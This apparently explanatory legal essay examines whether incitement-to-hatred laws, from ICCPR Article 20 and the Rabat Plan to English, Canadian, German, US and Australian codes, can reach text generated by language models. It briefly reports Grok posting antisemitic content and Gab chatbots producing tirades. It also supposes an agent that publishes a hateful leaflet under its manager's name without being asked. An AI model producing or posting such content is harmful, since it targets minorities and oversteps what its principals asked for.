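# The intent requirement in incitement law and text generated by AI

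## What do Article 20 and the Rabat Plan require of a speaker's intent?

Incitement to hatred is speech that stirs up an audience against people because of their nationality, race or religion, so strongly that those people risk discrimination, hostility or violence. International human rights law requires states to prohibit it, and the main United Nations guidance treats it as intentional. That was a natural assumption when every pamphlet, sermon and broadcast had a human author. Now a large language model, a program that composes text in answer to a typed request, can write the pamphlet, perhaps without anyone intending the words or their effect. How serious a problem this is depends on what the law means by intent and how strictly it requires it.

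The rule is in Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966 and that 167 states had joined by 2012. It reads: "Any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination ..." This obligation binds states, so a person who gives a hateful speech does not breach the Covenant, though a state with no law against that speech may well do so.

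The law that Article 20 requires does not have to be criminal law. Negotiators chose the phrase "prohibition by law" as a compromise, according to *Prohibiting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence* (2012), a policy brief from ARTICLE 19, a London organisation that campaigns for free expression. La Rue, the UN's independent expert on the subject, read the clause the same way in his report *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2012).

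Article 20(2) does not contain the word "intent". The organization ARTICLE 19 acknowledges this but finds the requirement in the word "advocacy", which it says necessarily implies intention. Case law offered little guidance, because by 2012 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, had issued only three decisions interpreting the clause. All three concerned antisemitic speech, and the Committee took a different approach in each.

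### The Rabat Plan of Action

In 2011 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) held regional workshops on incitement in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago de Chile, where experts compared countries' laws and court decisions. They found that authorities left real incitement unprosecuted and also used vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. The experts combined the findings at a closing meeting in Rabat, Morocco, and adopted the Rabat Plan of Action on 5 October 2012. It appeared in January 2013 as UN document A/HRC/22/17/Add.4, an addendum to OHCHR's *Annual report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013).

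About 45 experts took part over the five meetings. Governments could attend only as observers, and no state signed or ratified the Plan. It is therefore guidance on how to carry out a treaty duty, and a court does not breach a treaty merely by reading Article 20(2) differently from the Plan. The Plan is still influential. Later resolutions of the UN Human Rights Council refer to it, as ARTICLE 19's *Tackling Hate* (2022) notes, and the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about posts has borrowed its test.

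The Plan defines its terms in a footnote. "Hatred" and "hostility" both mean "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation towards the target group". "Advocacy" requires "an intention to promote hatred publicly" towards that group. "Incitement" means statements about a group defined by nationality, race or religion that put its members at imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence.

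The Rabat experts took these definitions from Principle 12 of ARTICLE 19's *The Camden principles on freedom of expression and equality* (2009), which the organisation prepared after meetings with UN officials, academics and campaigners in London. ARTICLE 19 describes the principles as a "progressive interpretation" of international law, which amounts to admitting that they go somewhat beyond what states have agreed. The Plan only recommends that legislators consider drawing on them. The most explicit statement that advocacy involves intent therefore began in a campaigning organisation's document and reached UN guidance through a footnote. This does not make the statement wrong, since it is hard to see how anyone could advocate something by accident, but the definition has less authority behind it than its frequent citation might suggest.

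La Rue cites the same Camden principle but with different wording, defining advocacy as "explicit, intentional, public and active support and promotion of hatred". A speaker who only hints at hatred might fall outside this definition, but would not escape the Camden wording in the same way.

### The six parts, and what the intent part excludes

For expression that might amount to a crime, the experts proposed six matters for a court to examine, now known as the Rabat test:

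- Context: the social and political situation at the time of the speech.
- Speaker: the standing of the person or organisation with the audience.
- Intent: whether the speaker meant to advocate hatred and to incite.
- Content and form: what the speaker said, how directly and in what style.
- Extent: how public the speech was, how far it reached and how often the speaker repeated it.
- Likelihood, including imminence: whether there was a reasonable probability of real action against the group.

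According to OHCHR's published report, Article 20 "anticipates intent", and negligence and recklessness are not enough for an offence under it because the article covers advocacy and incitement "rather than the mere distribution or circulation of material".

An earlier version, OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), has "requires intent" where the published text has "anticipates intent". That difference matters little, since both versions rule out recklessness. A second change may matter more. Negligence and recklessness do not suffice for "an article 20 situation" in the earlier version, or for "an act to be an offence under article 20" in the published one. The earlier wording puts unintended speech outside the article altogether. The published wording could mean only that unintended speech is not a criminal offence, leaving open what else a state might do about it under Article 20(2).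 ARTICLE 19 takes the broader view and would require intent in every incitement case, including civil ones.

The remark about distribution protects people who pass on hateful material for some purpose of their own. Jersild v. Denmark, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1994 under a different treaty, shows the kind of person the experts may have had in mind. A Danish court had convicted a journalist of complicity for broadcasting a television programme in which racist extremists gave their views. He had sought out their remarks and edited the programme so that the most offensive ones stood out. The European Court still found the conviction disproportionate because he was trying to expose a matter of public concern.

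Under the Rabat Plan, intent also "requires the activation of a triangular relationship" between the subject of the speech act, its object and the audience. This means that a speaker addresses an audience about a target group. If any of the three is missing, there is no incitement. A woman who shouts abuse at a member of a minority on an empty street has a target but no audience. She may be guilty of threats or harassment, which states can prohibit separately, but she has not incited anyone. An employee who writes a hateful speech and leaves it in a locked drawer has not incited anyone either.

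### Promoting hatred and moving people to act

A speaker can have the intention to promote hatred, which advocacy requires, without the intention to move an audience to act, which incitement requires. A retired man who fills a blog with contempt for a religious minority, but who would be horrified if a reader threw a stone, has only the first. A campaign consultant who whips up hatred to get a mob outside a polling station has both, even if she feels nothing about the minority. Her private feelings do not matter under the Camden definition, which concerns what a speaker is trying to bring about in others.

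The definitions mention only the intention to promote hatred. They define incitement by the risk that a statement creates, without mentioning what the speaker wanted. The commentary is clearer that the speaker must also intend to incite the audience. For ARTICLE 19, the decisive point is that inciters want others to act on an opinion as well as to share it. La Rue holds that advocacy of hatred is not an offence in itself, and lists the speaker's intent to incite discrimination, hostility or violence among the elements he considers essential. He also repeats a principle from a 2001 joint statement on racism and the media, that nobody should be penalised for spreading hate speech without proof of such an intention. The Plan probably requires both intentions too, since the experts based the exclusion of recklessness on the words "advocacy" and "incitement" together, though they could have said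 so more plainly.

Requiring that a speaker intend to move an audience can leave harmful speech unpunished. In 1996 the Brazilian entertainer Tiririca released a song that consisted largely of a tirade about the smell and hair of black women. According to ARTICLE 19's summary, a court dismissed the criminal charges because the song's purpose was to entertain and there was no real intent to incite discrimination. That lack of intent did not make the song less harmful to black women who heard it on the radio. Defenders of the intent requirement can answer that criminal punishment needs a guilty person as well as an injured one, and that without the requirement the same law would apply to journalists, historians and satirists. Both points seem right, which is why so much depends on the type of sanction.

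For criminal sanctions, OHCHR treats intent as a strict requirement. Its *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* says the Plan "suggests that each of the six parts" needs to be fulfilled before a statement amounts to a crime. UN guidance for field staff, in an extract reproduced by the Carter Center, sets the same requirement. The Plan's own paragraph is looser and only proposes the six-part test. Context is a matter of degree, so it is also a little odd to speak of "fulfilling" it. The rule is easy to apply to intent, and its effect is severe, because without intent there is no crime, however vicious the text and however likely the violence.

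### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Lawyers rank states of mind from wanting a harm down to overlooking it. Purpose means wanting the result, as when a boy throws a stone at a neighbour's window in order to break it. Knowledge means being practically certain of a result without necessarily wanting it, as when he throws the stone at a wasp on the window, knowing that the glass will break too. Recklessness means knowing of a risk and taking it without justification, as when he plays football beside the window, realises that the ball may well hit it, and carries on because moving is a nuisance. Negligence means failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, as when his father mows over loose gravel and never thinks that stones might fly at the window.

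Purpose satisfies the Rabat Plan's intent requirement, but recklessness and negligence do not. A man is reckless if he forwards an anonymous leaflet against a minority to a large chat group because he finds it funny, though he knows some members are looking for a fight. He commits no offence under the Rabat test, but some national laws require less than intent and might cover him.

Knowledge is hard to classify because the experts did not mention it. Other bodies of law usually count it as a form of intent. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person intends a consequence if he "means to cause that consequence" or is aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The Supreme Court of Canada similarly required in R. v. Keegstra (1990) that a person accused of promoting hatred either desire that result or foresee it as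 certain or substantially certain.

ARTICLE 19's own proposal has three elements: purposely striving to advocate hatred, purposely striving to target a protected group, and being aware of consequences that "will occur or might occur" if events run their normal course. Knowing that something might occur is very close to recklessness, which the same brief excludes. The proposal is still coherent if one reads the elements together, so that the speaker must have purpose about the hatred but need only be aware of the violence that follows. That reading weakens the requirement of intent to move an audience to act, because it covers someone who wants his readers to hate but is indifferent to what they might do next. The difference matters little for a demagogue in front of a crowd, who normally intends both to promote hatred and to move the audience to act. It could decide the case for someone who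 only knows that a machine might produce incitement.

### What states may restrict without intent

Article 20(2) follows Article 19, which protects freedom of expression. Under Article 19(3), states may limit that freedom only through a law clear enough for people to know what they may say. The limit must serve one of a closed list of aims: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which the Rabat experts took to mean that the state has chosen the least intrusive measure available and that the benefit outweighs the harm to free expression, including the harm from any penalties. The state has the burden of proof and must show the precise nature of the threat and, in the words of ARTICLE 19's 2022 guide, "a direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat. According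 to the guide, blasphemy laws do not meet these conditions because protecting a religion from insult is not one of the listed aims.

Incitement laws must also pass this test. In its 2011 General Comment No. 34 on free expression, the Human Rights Committee stated that all acts covered by Article 20 are subject to Article 19(3), according to a summary in the legal newsletter IRIS. A state cannot defend a vague or excessive hate speech law just by pointing to its duty under Article 20(2).

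The Article 19(3) test contains no requirement about the speaker's state of mind. UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center confirms that states may restrict certain hate speech that falls short of incitement if they meet the test's three conditions. In Faurisson v. France (1996), three members of the Human Rights Committee gave a reason for such restrictions. They wrote that a narrow incitement law may not fully protect people when those who spread hatred use sophisticated forms of speech that the law does not cover but whose effects are as harmful as those of open incitement.

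Ross v. Canada (2000) involved such a restriction. Malcolm Ross, a schoolteacher, lost his teaching post after making antisemitic statements in books and interviews, though no criminal court convicted him. The Committee found no violation of his freedom of expression because it was reasonable to anticipate a causal link between his statements and the "poisoned school environment" that Jewish children experienced. ARTICLE 19's criticism that the Committee hardly examined the facts behind that link is fair.

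The Plan sorts expression into three classes to reflect these differences. The first is a criminal offence. The second is not criminal but may justify a civil suit or an administrative sanction, such as the removal of Ross from the classroom. The third attracts no sanction but "still raises concern in terms of tolerance, civility and respect for the rights of ...". ARTICLE 19's guide similarly divides speech into what states must prohibit, what they may restrict and what they must leave alone. The two divisions do not quite match, because a state can meet its duty to prohibit incitement through civil law. Either way, hateful text without an inciting speaker behind it falls outside the criminal class but may still be open to civil or administrative restriction.

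### How a prompt becomes an output

The Rabat test assumes that someone chose the words. Several parties contribute to a text generated by a language model, and it can be produced without any of them choosing its sentences.

The provider is the company that trains the model and makes it available. Its engineers run a program on an enormous collection of text, and the program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model is good at predicting the next word or word fragment. Further training on sample answers and people's ratings of answers teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The operator is the person or company that builds a service or bot on the model. Operators write standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, such as to answer as a bank clerk or to joke like an insult comedian. The user is the person who types the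 request, or prompt. One party can fill more than one role. OpenAI is both provider and operator of ChatGPT, and a hobbyist who runs a bot for his own amusement is both operator and user.

When a prompt arrives, software joins it to the operator's instructions and splits the combined text into fragments. The model calculates how likely each fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the model produces a stop signal. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce different outputs. No human reads the output before it appears.

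Suppose a user asks for a rousing speech about the migrants in his town, and the output calls on residents to drive them out. He chose the subject and tone, but he may have wanted either this or something about housing. The operator wrote instructions about style months ago, and the provider's staff have never heard of the town. A court could assess the speech's content, context and likely effect much as it would for any other speech, but the speaker and intent parts of the Rabat test require a particular person with a particular aim.

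While the speech stays in the chat window, its only audience is the person who asked for it, so the triangle of speaker, target group and audience is incomplete. If that person reads it, approves of it and posts it under their own name, it hardly matters that a machine drafted it, because they have adopted the words and can intend their effect. A bot that publishes its output automatically is a harder case. The text has a target group and an audience as soon as it goes up, but the people who might count as the speaker learn what it says at the same time as everyone else.

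## Do all laws against incitement require intent?

Some incitement laws apply to people who never meant to stir up anything. The Rabat Plan, whose test requires intent, is guidance on one article of one treaty, and other treaties and national criminal codes use different wording. If every incitement law followed the Rabat test, a bot that posted hateful text against everyone's wishes would be unlikely to lead to a conviction.

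### The racial discrimination convention

Article 4(a) of the 1965 International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (ICERD), as reproduced by the Carter Center, obliges states to punish "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", and lists incitement to racial discrimination separately. The clause does not mention the disseminator's intent. It expressly covers the mere distribution that the Rabat experts contrasted with advocacy, so their reason for excluding recklessness does not apply. Someone who delivers racist leaflets for an hourly wage and doesn't care what they say has arguably disseminated ideas of racial superiority without advocating them.

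Article 4 can arguably be read more narrowly, because it requires states to act with "due regard" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to the rights listed in the convention, including free expression. A government can rely on those words to build an intent requirement into its own law. The organization ARTICLE 19 recommends interpreting Article 4(a) in compliance with Article 20(2) of the ICCPR. That interpretation would also require intent.

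The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the convention, listed dissemination as a separate offence in General Recommendation No. 15 of 1993. It applied that view in TBB Turkish Union v. Germany, decided in February 2013. Thilo Sarrazin, a former finance senator of Berlin, had told a magazine that many of the city's Turkish and Arab residents had no productive function except selling fruit and vegetables. German prosecutors dropped the case. The committee found that Germany had breached the convention, and its reasoning depended on the content of the remarks. One member, Carlos Manuel Vázquez, dissented in an opinion that is among the early UN texts to cite the Rabat Plan, according to *Taking Stock of the Impact of the Rabat Plan of Action* (Parmar, 2018).

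Six months later, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination moved closer to the Plan. Its *General recommendation No. 35* (2013) still asks states to punish all dissemination of racist ideas "by whatever means", but says they should take into account "the intention of the speaker" and the likelihood that the conduct the speaker wanted will follow. The committee calls these "important elements" of incitement offences and applies them to dissemination too. It also says states should reserve criminal law for serious cases.

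Taking intention into account is weaker than requiring it. Under the Rabat test as OHCHR explains it, a court that finds no intent must acquit, but under General Recommendation No. 35 it could perhaps weigh the lack of intent against an obvious danger and still convict. The recommendation's wording allows this, though the committee may not have meant it to.

### The Human Rights Committee

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, came close to defining intent but did not do so. A draft of General Comment No. 34 that it considered in January 2010 defined advocacy as "public forms of expression that are intended to elicit action or response". The draft defined incitement by the likelihood of imminent discrimination, hostility or violence, without mentioning the speaker's aims. Under these definitions, a speaker had to want some reaction, though not necessarily a violent one.

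The UN Human Rights Committee left both definitions out of the final text of its 2011 general comment. The three paragraphs on Article 20 explain how it relates to Article 19 and do not mention intent. The Committee did not necessarily reject the definitions, since committees often cut what they cannot agree on. But the general comment is not authority for an intent requirement.

The UN Human Rights Committee had another chance to rule on intent in Rabbae v. Netherlands (2016), but did not. An appeal court had ordered Dutch prosecutors to charge the anti-immigration politician Geert Wilders with group insult and with incitement to hatred and discrimination. The Amsterdam District Court acquitted him in June 2011, and three Muslims of Moroccan nationality complained to the Committee that the acquittal left them unprotected. The Dutch government replied, among other things, that UN and regional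 bodies oppose penalties for hate speech unless the speaker intended to incite. The Committee found no violation, because the Netherlands had a law against incitement and had prosecuted Wilders under it. Article 20(2), which the Committee described as "crafted narrowly", does not oblige a state to secure a conviction.

Some members did address intent in separate opinions. Sarah Cleveland and Mauro Politi, who agreed with the outcome, pointed out that the Committee had never defined "advocacy" or "incitement". In their view, advocacy of hatred falls under Article 20(2) only if it has "the intention of inciting to discrimination, hostility or violence", which makes the clause much narrower than Article 4 of ICERD. They also observed that a criminal conviction generally requires a more culpable state of mind than a civil judgment. Olivier de Frouville would have found a violation, but he also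 looked for intent. He thought the words themselves showed an intention to promote hatred publicly, including the remark that Moroccans "are really violent" (his opinion is in French).

Members who disagreed about Wilders agreed that intention matters, but they speak only for themselves, and De Frouville's method works best when the words have an author.

### European instruments

The EU's Framework Decision of 2008 obliges member states to punish certain "intentional conduct", namely "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues explain in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) that the offence includes distributing "tracts, pictures or other material" and that states may add conditions, such as a disturbance of public order. Someone who circulates a text written by another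 person, or presumably by a machine, can therefore commit the offence, but only if they act intentionally. The decision sets a minimum, so a state that also punishes recklessness does not breach it.

The Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, ECRI, asked states in its General Policy Recommendation No. 15 (2015) to use criminal law against public hate speech that "is intended or can reasonably be expected to incite" violence, intimidation, hostility or discrimination, if no milder measure would work. The words after "or" describe negligence, so a speaker who did not expect to incite any of these could still be guilty.

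ECRI explains this breadth by saying that intent can be hard to prove when speakers use coded language or present their hatred as fact. That is a reason to cover people who hide their intent, but not obviously a reason to punish anyone over a text that had no intent behind it, which the wording would also allow. The recommendation does not bind states, so its effect depends on what national legislators do with it.

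### National criminal laws

The law in England and Wales does not always require intent to stir up racial hatred. Under section 18 of the Public Order Act 1986, a person who uses threatening, abusive or insulting words commits an offence if "he intends thereby to stir up racial hatred", or if such hatred is "likely to be stirred up" in the circumstances. But someone who did not intend to stir up hatred is not guilty if he neither meant his words to be threatening, abusive or insulting nor knew that they might be.

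Section 19 applies the same two standards to publishing and distributing written material, with a different defence. A publisher who did not intend to stir up hatred must prove that he did not know what the material contained and had no reason to suspect that it was threatening, abusive or insulting. This defence would protect a shopkeeper who sold a sealed parcel of magazines, but would be much less help to someone whose bot had been posting slurs for a week.

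Parliament required intent for the offence of stirring up religious hatred. Section 29B, which it added in 2006, covers only threatening words, not abusive or insulting ones, and applies only if the person using them "intends thereby to stir up religious hatred". The government had wanted the offence to also cover words likely to stir up hatred, even without intent. Comedians and writers campaigned against this, and the House of Lords rewrote the bill. The government tried to reverse the changes in the House of Commons but failed, once by a single vote.

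English courts treat Sikhs as an ethnic group as well as a religious one. A threatening text about Sikhs can therefore be criminal because of its likely effect, while the same text about Muslims is criminal only if somebody intended to stir up hatred. Neither offence contains a rule for finding the intention behind machine-generated text. The Online Safety Act 2023 does contain one, which applies to the duties of online platforms.

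Canada's main offence has a stricter mental element. Section 319(2) of the Criminal Code applies to anyone who "wilfully promotes hatred" against an identifiable group, other than in private conversation. The Supreme Court upheld the offence by four votes to three in 1990, in the case of James Keegstra, an Alberta schoolteacher who had taught his pupils antisemitic conspiracy theories and expected them to repeat the theories in exams. The majority relied partly on a narrow reading of "wilfully", under which the speaker must want to promote hatred or foresee that result as almost certain.

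The Court took that reading from a 1979 Ontario case, R. v. Buzzanga and Durocher. Two French-speaking men had handed out a leaflet full of hostility towards French Canadians. They said they wanted to provoke a reaction in favour of a French-language school. The appeal court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had treated a wish to cause an uproar as a wish to promote hatred. The offence required more than deliberately writing a hateful leaflet.

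On the day of the Keegstra judgment, the same court upheld a civil rule that did not require intent. John Ross Taylor had run a telephone line that played recorded antisemitic messages. The Canadian Human Rights Act prohibited repeated telephone messages "likely to expose" people to hatred or contempt because of their race or religion. The majority reasoned that a law against discrimination may focus on effects, and that omitting intent was acceptable because a civil order has milder consequences than a criminal conviction. Parliament repealed the provision in 2013, after years of complaints that it restricted too much speech.

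Section 130 of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred. According to case law that Zufall and colleagues quote, the incitement must be "objectively capable and subjectively intended" to create or intensify a hostile attitude. A text that could well stir up hatred meets only the first condition if nobody intended that effect. But German criminal law generally treats people as intending a result if they see that it is possible and accept it. English-speaking lawyers would call some of those people reckless. It is harder to say how far this broader notion of intent can satisfy the words "subjectively intended", because inciting implies an aim.

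In practice, the subjective condition may have little effect on the outcome when a post has a human author. Zufall and colleagues had volunteers invent 156 hateful posts, which were never published, and asked German prosecutors to judge them under section 130. The prosecutors had only the text, and they agreed closely about which posts would be punishable. Yet the volunteers were following a researcher's instructions and presumably had no wish to stir up hatred. Readers infer an intention when the wording suggests one, which is usually sound for a real post but was mistaken here.

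The United States has the narrowest rule. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of "revengeance" at a filmed rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), a case about threats, the Court described incitement as requiring specific intent, which it said was "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge". The Brandenburg test also covers only lawless action, so even a speaker who openly wants an audience to hate a minority commits no incitement offence. The United States joined the ICCPR with a reservation to Article 20 for this reason.

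Recent legislation has moved in different directions. Australia weakened its federal intent requirement in February 2025. The Criminal Code had punished a person who intentionally urged violence against a group, "intending that force or violence will occur". Under the Criminal Code Amendment (Hate Crimes) Act 2025, the urging must still be intentional, but recklessness about whether violence will occur is enough. New South Wales created an offence of intentionally inciting racial hatred in the same month. Canada's Bill C-9, as the government introduced it in September 2025, kept the word "wilfully" for a new offence of promoting hatred by displaying certain symbols.

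The Australian change affects the distinction between promoting hatred and moving people to act. Unlike the old offence, the new one covers a campaigner who urges followers to attack a mosque without caring whether they do. Neither offence covers a machine's owner who never urged anyone to do anything.

### Incitement to genocide and crimes against humanity

Article III of the 1948 Genocide Convention makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" punishable, even if no genocide follows. The phrase does not mention intent, but the international tribunal for Rwanda required it in 1998, when it convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of Taba. The tribunal held that an inciter must intend to provoke others to commit genocide and must also share the specific intent of that crime, which is to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. A broadcaster who reads out a call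 to massacre for money, hoping that nobody will follow it, would not meet this intent requirement.

International criminal law has no equivalent offence for crimes against humanity, such as a widespread campaign of murder or torture against civilians. Inducing such a crime is punishable only if somebody commits or attempts it. States are negotiating a new convention on these crimes. *Ensuring the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Addresses Direct and Public Incitement* (2026), by FIDH, an international federation of human rights organisations, proposes adding the missing offence. It argues that prosecutors could then act before the violence begins.

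According to FIDH's explanatory note, the offence would require "the requisite intent" and would not capture negligent or reckless speech. The proposed clause does not include that limit. It covers "directly and publicly inciting others to commit crimes against humanity", whether or not the crimes follow. FIDH could reply that the genocide clause doesn't state an intent requirement either, and that judges supplied one. But those judges could draw on the special purpose in the definition of genocide, which most crimes against humanity lack. Each state would also have to write the offence into its own criminal law, and some might settle for recklessness. If excluding negligent and reckless speech matters as much as the note suggests, it would be safer to put the exclusion in the clause.

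### Did the Rabat experts find intent in Article 20, or add it?

Those who think the experts found the intent requirement in Article 20 start from its word "advocacy". They can also point out that the idea was circulating well before the Rabat Plan of October 2012. The joint statement on racism and the media dates from 2001, and the Human Rights Committee's draft from January 2010. In February 2011, three UN special rapporteurs proposed "public intent" as one of several objective criteria for incitement laws. Parmar notes that the European Court of Human Rights quoted their submission in 2018, in a case about the punk band Pussy Riot. Parmar also treats the Rabat Plan as an elaboration of what Article 20 already required.

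The drafting history gives this side some support. Cleveland and Politi cite a 1955 UN record according to which some delegates feared that a ban on advocacy of hatred would lead to abuse. The negotiators therefore limited the ban to advocacy that "constitutes incitement". An intent requirement is consistent with that caution but does not follow from it, because a requirement of likely harm would also have narrowed the clause.

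Against this, the treaty does not mention intent, and the Committee removed it from its own draft. In its decisions, the Committee also tends to consider words and effects. Taylor, the man with the telephone line, complained to the Committee before his case reached Canada's Supreme Court. The Committee rejected his complaint in 1983, writing that his opinions "clearly constitute the advocacy of racial or religious hatred" (Temperman, 2019, in *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*). In Faurisson and Ross, it asked whether the statements were "of a nature as to raise or strengthen" antisemitic feeling. None of this language refers to the speaker's purpose. However, Faurisson and Ross are weak evidence about Article 20 because the question in those cases was whether a state could restrict the speech, which Article 19(3) governs.

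The word "incitement" can support either view. Criminal lawyers usually use it for something done on purpose, but in ordinary English a careless remark can incite a riot. The treaty's French and Spanish texts are as authentic as the English. Where the English has "advocacy", the French has "appel" (a call) and the Spanish has "apología" (a defence or glorification). All three words describe things people normally do deliberately, but none establishes whether the speaker must also want the audience to act.

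The experts probably found one requirement in the treaty and made another more precise. The treaty's wording gives good support for requiring an intention to promote hatred. There is much less support for the rule that recklessness about the audience's reaction can never be enough. That rule rests on the Plan itself, earlier statements by UN experts, and the opinions of individual Committee members. A state that punished a man who deliberately spread hatred and was reckless about the violence it might cause would contradict the Rabat Plan, but would not clearly contradict the ICCPR.

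### The laws compared

The last column of the table covers cases where nobody wanted the text to stir up hatred or violence, though a person may have published it or set up the machine that published it.

| Rule | Operative words | Mental state | Could a text that nobody intended fall under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR, Article 20(2) | "advocacy of … hatred that constitutes incitement" | Unstated; intent on the Rabat reading | Not as a crime under the Rabat test; the Committee has not ruled |
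| ICERD, Article 4(a) | "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred" | Unstated; General Recommendation No. 35 makes intention a factor | Possibly, if a person disseminates it |
| EU Framework Decision (2008) | "intentional conduct" | Intent | No, though states may go further |
| ECRI Recommendation No. 15 (not binding) | "intended or can reasonably be expected to incite" | Intent or negligence | Yes |
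| England and Wales, racial hatred | "intends" or "likely" | Intent, or likely effect with defences for the unaware | Yes, if a person publishes it and has no defence |
| England and Wales, religious hatred | "intends thereby to stir up religious hatred" | Intent | No |
| Canada, Criminal Code s. 319(2) | "wilfully promotes hatred" | Purpose or near-certain foresight | No, unless a person foresaw the hatred as practically certain |
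| Canada, Human Rights Act s. 13 (civil; repealed) | "likely to expose" | None | Yes, while it was in force |
| Germany, Criminal Code s. 130 | "objectively capable and subjectively intended" (case law) | Intent | Probably not; accepting a known risk might count |
| United States, Brandenburg | "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" | Purpose or knowledge | No, unless a person knew that it would produce lawless action |
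| Australia, urging violence (since 2025) | "intentionally urges" | Intent to urge; recklessness about violence | No, because a person must intend to urge |
| Genocide Convention, Article III | "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" | Intent to incite and genocidal intent | No |
| FIDH's proposed offence (2026) | "directly and publicly inciting others" | Unstated in the clause; intent in the note | Not on FIDH's explanation; national laws could differ |

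## When a user asks for the text, whose speech is it?

Most incitement laws depend on what someone meant, so the same words can be a crime when one person posts them and harmless when another files them away. Suppose a language model writes a short leaflet that blames a religious minority for a town's troubles and urges readers to drive its members out. The five cases below all involve this same text, but they differ in who asked for it, who published it and why.

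### One leaflet, five cases

In case A, a man asks a chatbot for the leaflet and posts it in his town's Facebook group. The model composes the words, but he requests, reads and publishes them because he wants his neighbours to act on them. All three parts of the Rabat triangle are present, with the man as the speaker, the minority as the target and the group's members as the audience.

In case B, a novelist asks for the same leaflet because a character in her book finds it pushed under his door. She wants a convincing scene and saves the text in a folder where nobody else reads it, so the triangle has no audience and no speaker advocating anything. If she publishes the novel, she will have an audience but still no intention to incite, much as the journalist in Jersild v. Denmark broadcast racist remarks without wanting to spread racism.

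In Case C, a chatbot answers questions publicly on a social network. Someone asks it when the town's market opens, and it replies with the leaflet. The user wanted opening hours. The company behind the bot presumably wanted a popular product, and none of its staff saw the reply before it was posted. The reply has a target and an audience, but no speaker meant to incite anyone. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a similar event on 8 July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic stereotypes and praise of Hitler. The parallel is not exact, since some users had asked Grok leading questions.

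In case D, an operator gives a bot standing instructions to produce leaflets of this kind for anyone who mentions the town. He has not read this one, which the model composed while he was asleep, but he wanted texts like it to exist and to stir people up. The target is there, and so is an audience if the bot posts publicly. The doubtful side is the speaker, because the operator intended the kind of text without choosing the sentences. Gab, a far-right social network, has developed chatbots that produce antisemitic tirades, according to Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*

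Writing such instructions does not prove a wish to incite. Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, briefly created an Osama bin Laden chatbot, which predictably professed extremist beliefs. Hall did what the operator in case D does, but to test what the chatbot would produce. Allen also mentions a bot on the chatbot service Character.ai that played an Islamic State commander. Its creator seems to have meant it as satire or provocation.

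Case E involves an agent, a program that works towards a goal without asking for approval at each step. A campaign manager tells an agent to get more people to a council meeting, gives it the password to the campaign's account and goes on holiday. The agent writes the leaflet and posts it. Nobody asked for a leaflet or intended to promote hatred, so the triangle again has a target and an audience but no inciting speaker. Unlike the reply in case C, this text appears under a person's name, and readers will take it as hers.

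Law students argued about a similar tool in the 2023–24 Price Media Law Moot Court Competition. In the fictional case, *Una and OneAI v The State of Cero*, a state had convicted both a user and an AI company over a service called Run-My-Social-Media. One team argued for the company that such a service cannot publish or disseminate information at all. A student pleading has no legal authority, and a court that accepted this argument would still have to decide whether a person published the post through the tool or nobody did. That question, like the rest of cases C to E, depends on what the company or operator knew and wanted.

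### Publishing words that somebody else composed

Case A falls under ordinary law. Incitement laws are mainly concerned with publishing a text, rather than composing or requesting it, so what matters is a person's intent in publishing it. A politician who reads out a speech written by staff is still responsible for it.

Two English cases from the summer of 2024 show how little it matters who composed the words. On 29 July a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, and a false rumour spread that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. Within hours Lucy Connolly, a childminder, posted on X calling for mass deportation and for people to set fire to hotels housing immigrants. The sentencing judge, Inman, recorded in *Rex -v- Lucy Connolly* (2024) that she had pleaded guilty to distributing material with the intention of stirring up racial hatred. She was sentenced to two years and seven months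 in prison.

On 7 August, during the riots that followed, Tyler Kay posted very similar words with a hashtag in support of Connolly. The Crown Prosecution Service wrote in *Childminder admits inciting racial hatred over social media post* that Kay had shared Connolly's post, but in a separate announcement it wrote that he had posted his own. The difference had no legal importance, because the offence under section 19 of the Public Order Act was publishing the words, which he had done in either case.

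Kay pleaded guilty but denied that he had intended to stir up racial hatred, and put the posts down to his sense of humour. Section 19 also covers material that is merely likely to stir up such hatred, so he could be guilty even if this was true. Because intention affects the sentence, the judge heard him give evidence about it. The judge was sure that Kay had intended to stir up hatred, based on his intelligence, his close interest in the news, the timing and tone of the posts, and what else he put online (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Rex v. Tyler Kay*, 2024). Kay had told another user that something was "100% the plan". He had also reposted a screenshot of a stranger's message that gave a time and place for action against a firm of immigration solicitors, explaining that the original had disappeared and adding "Let's go".

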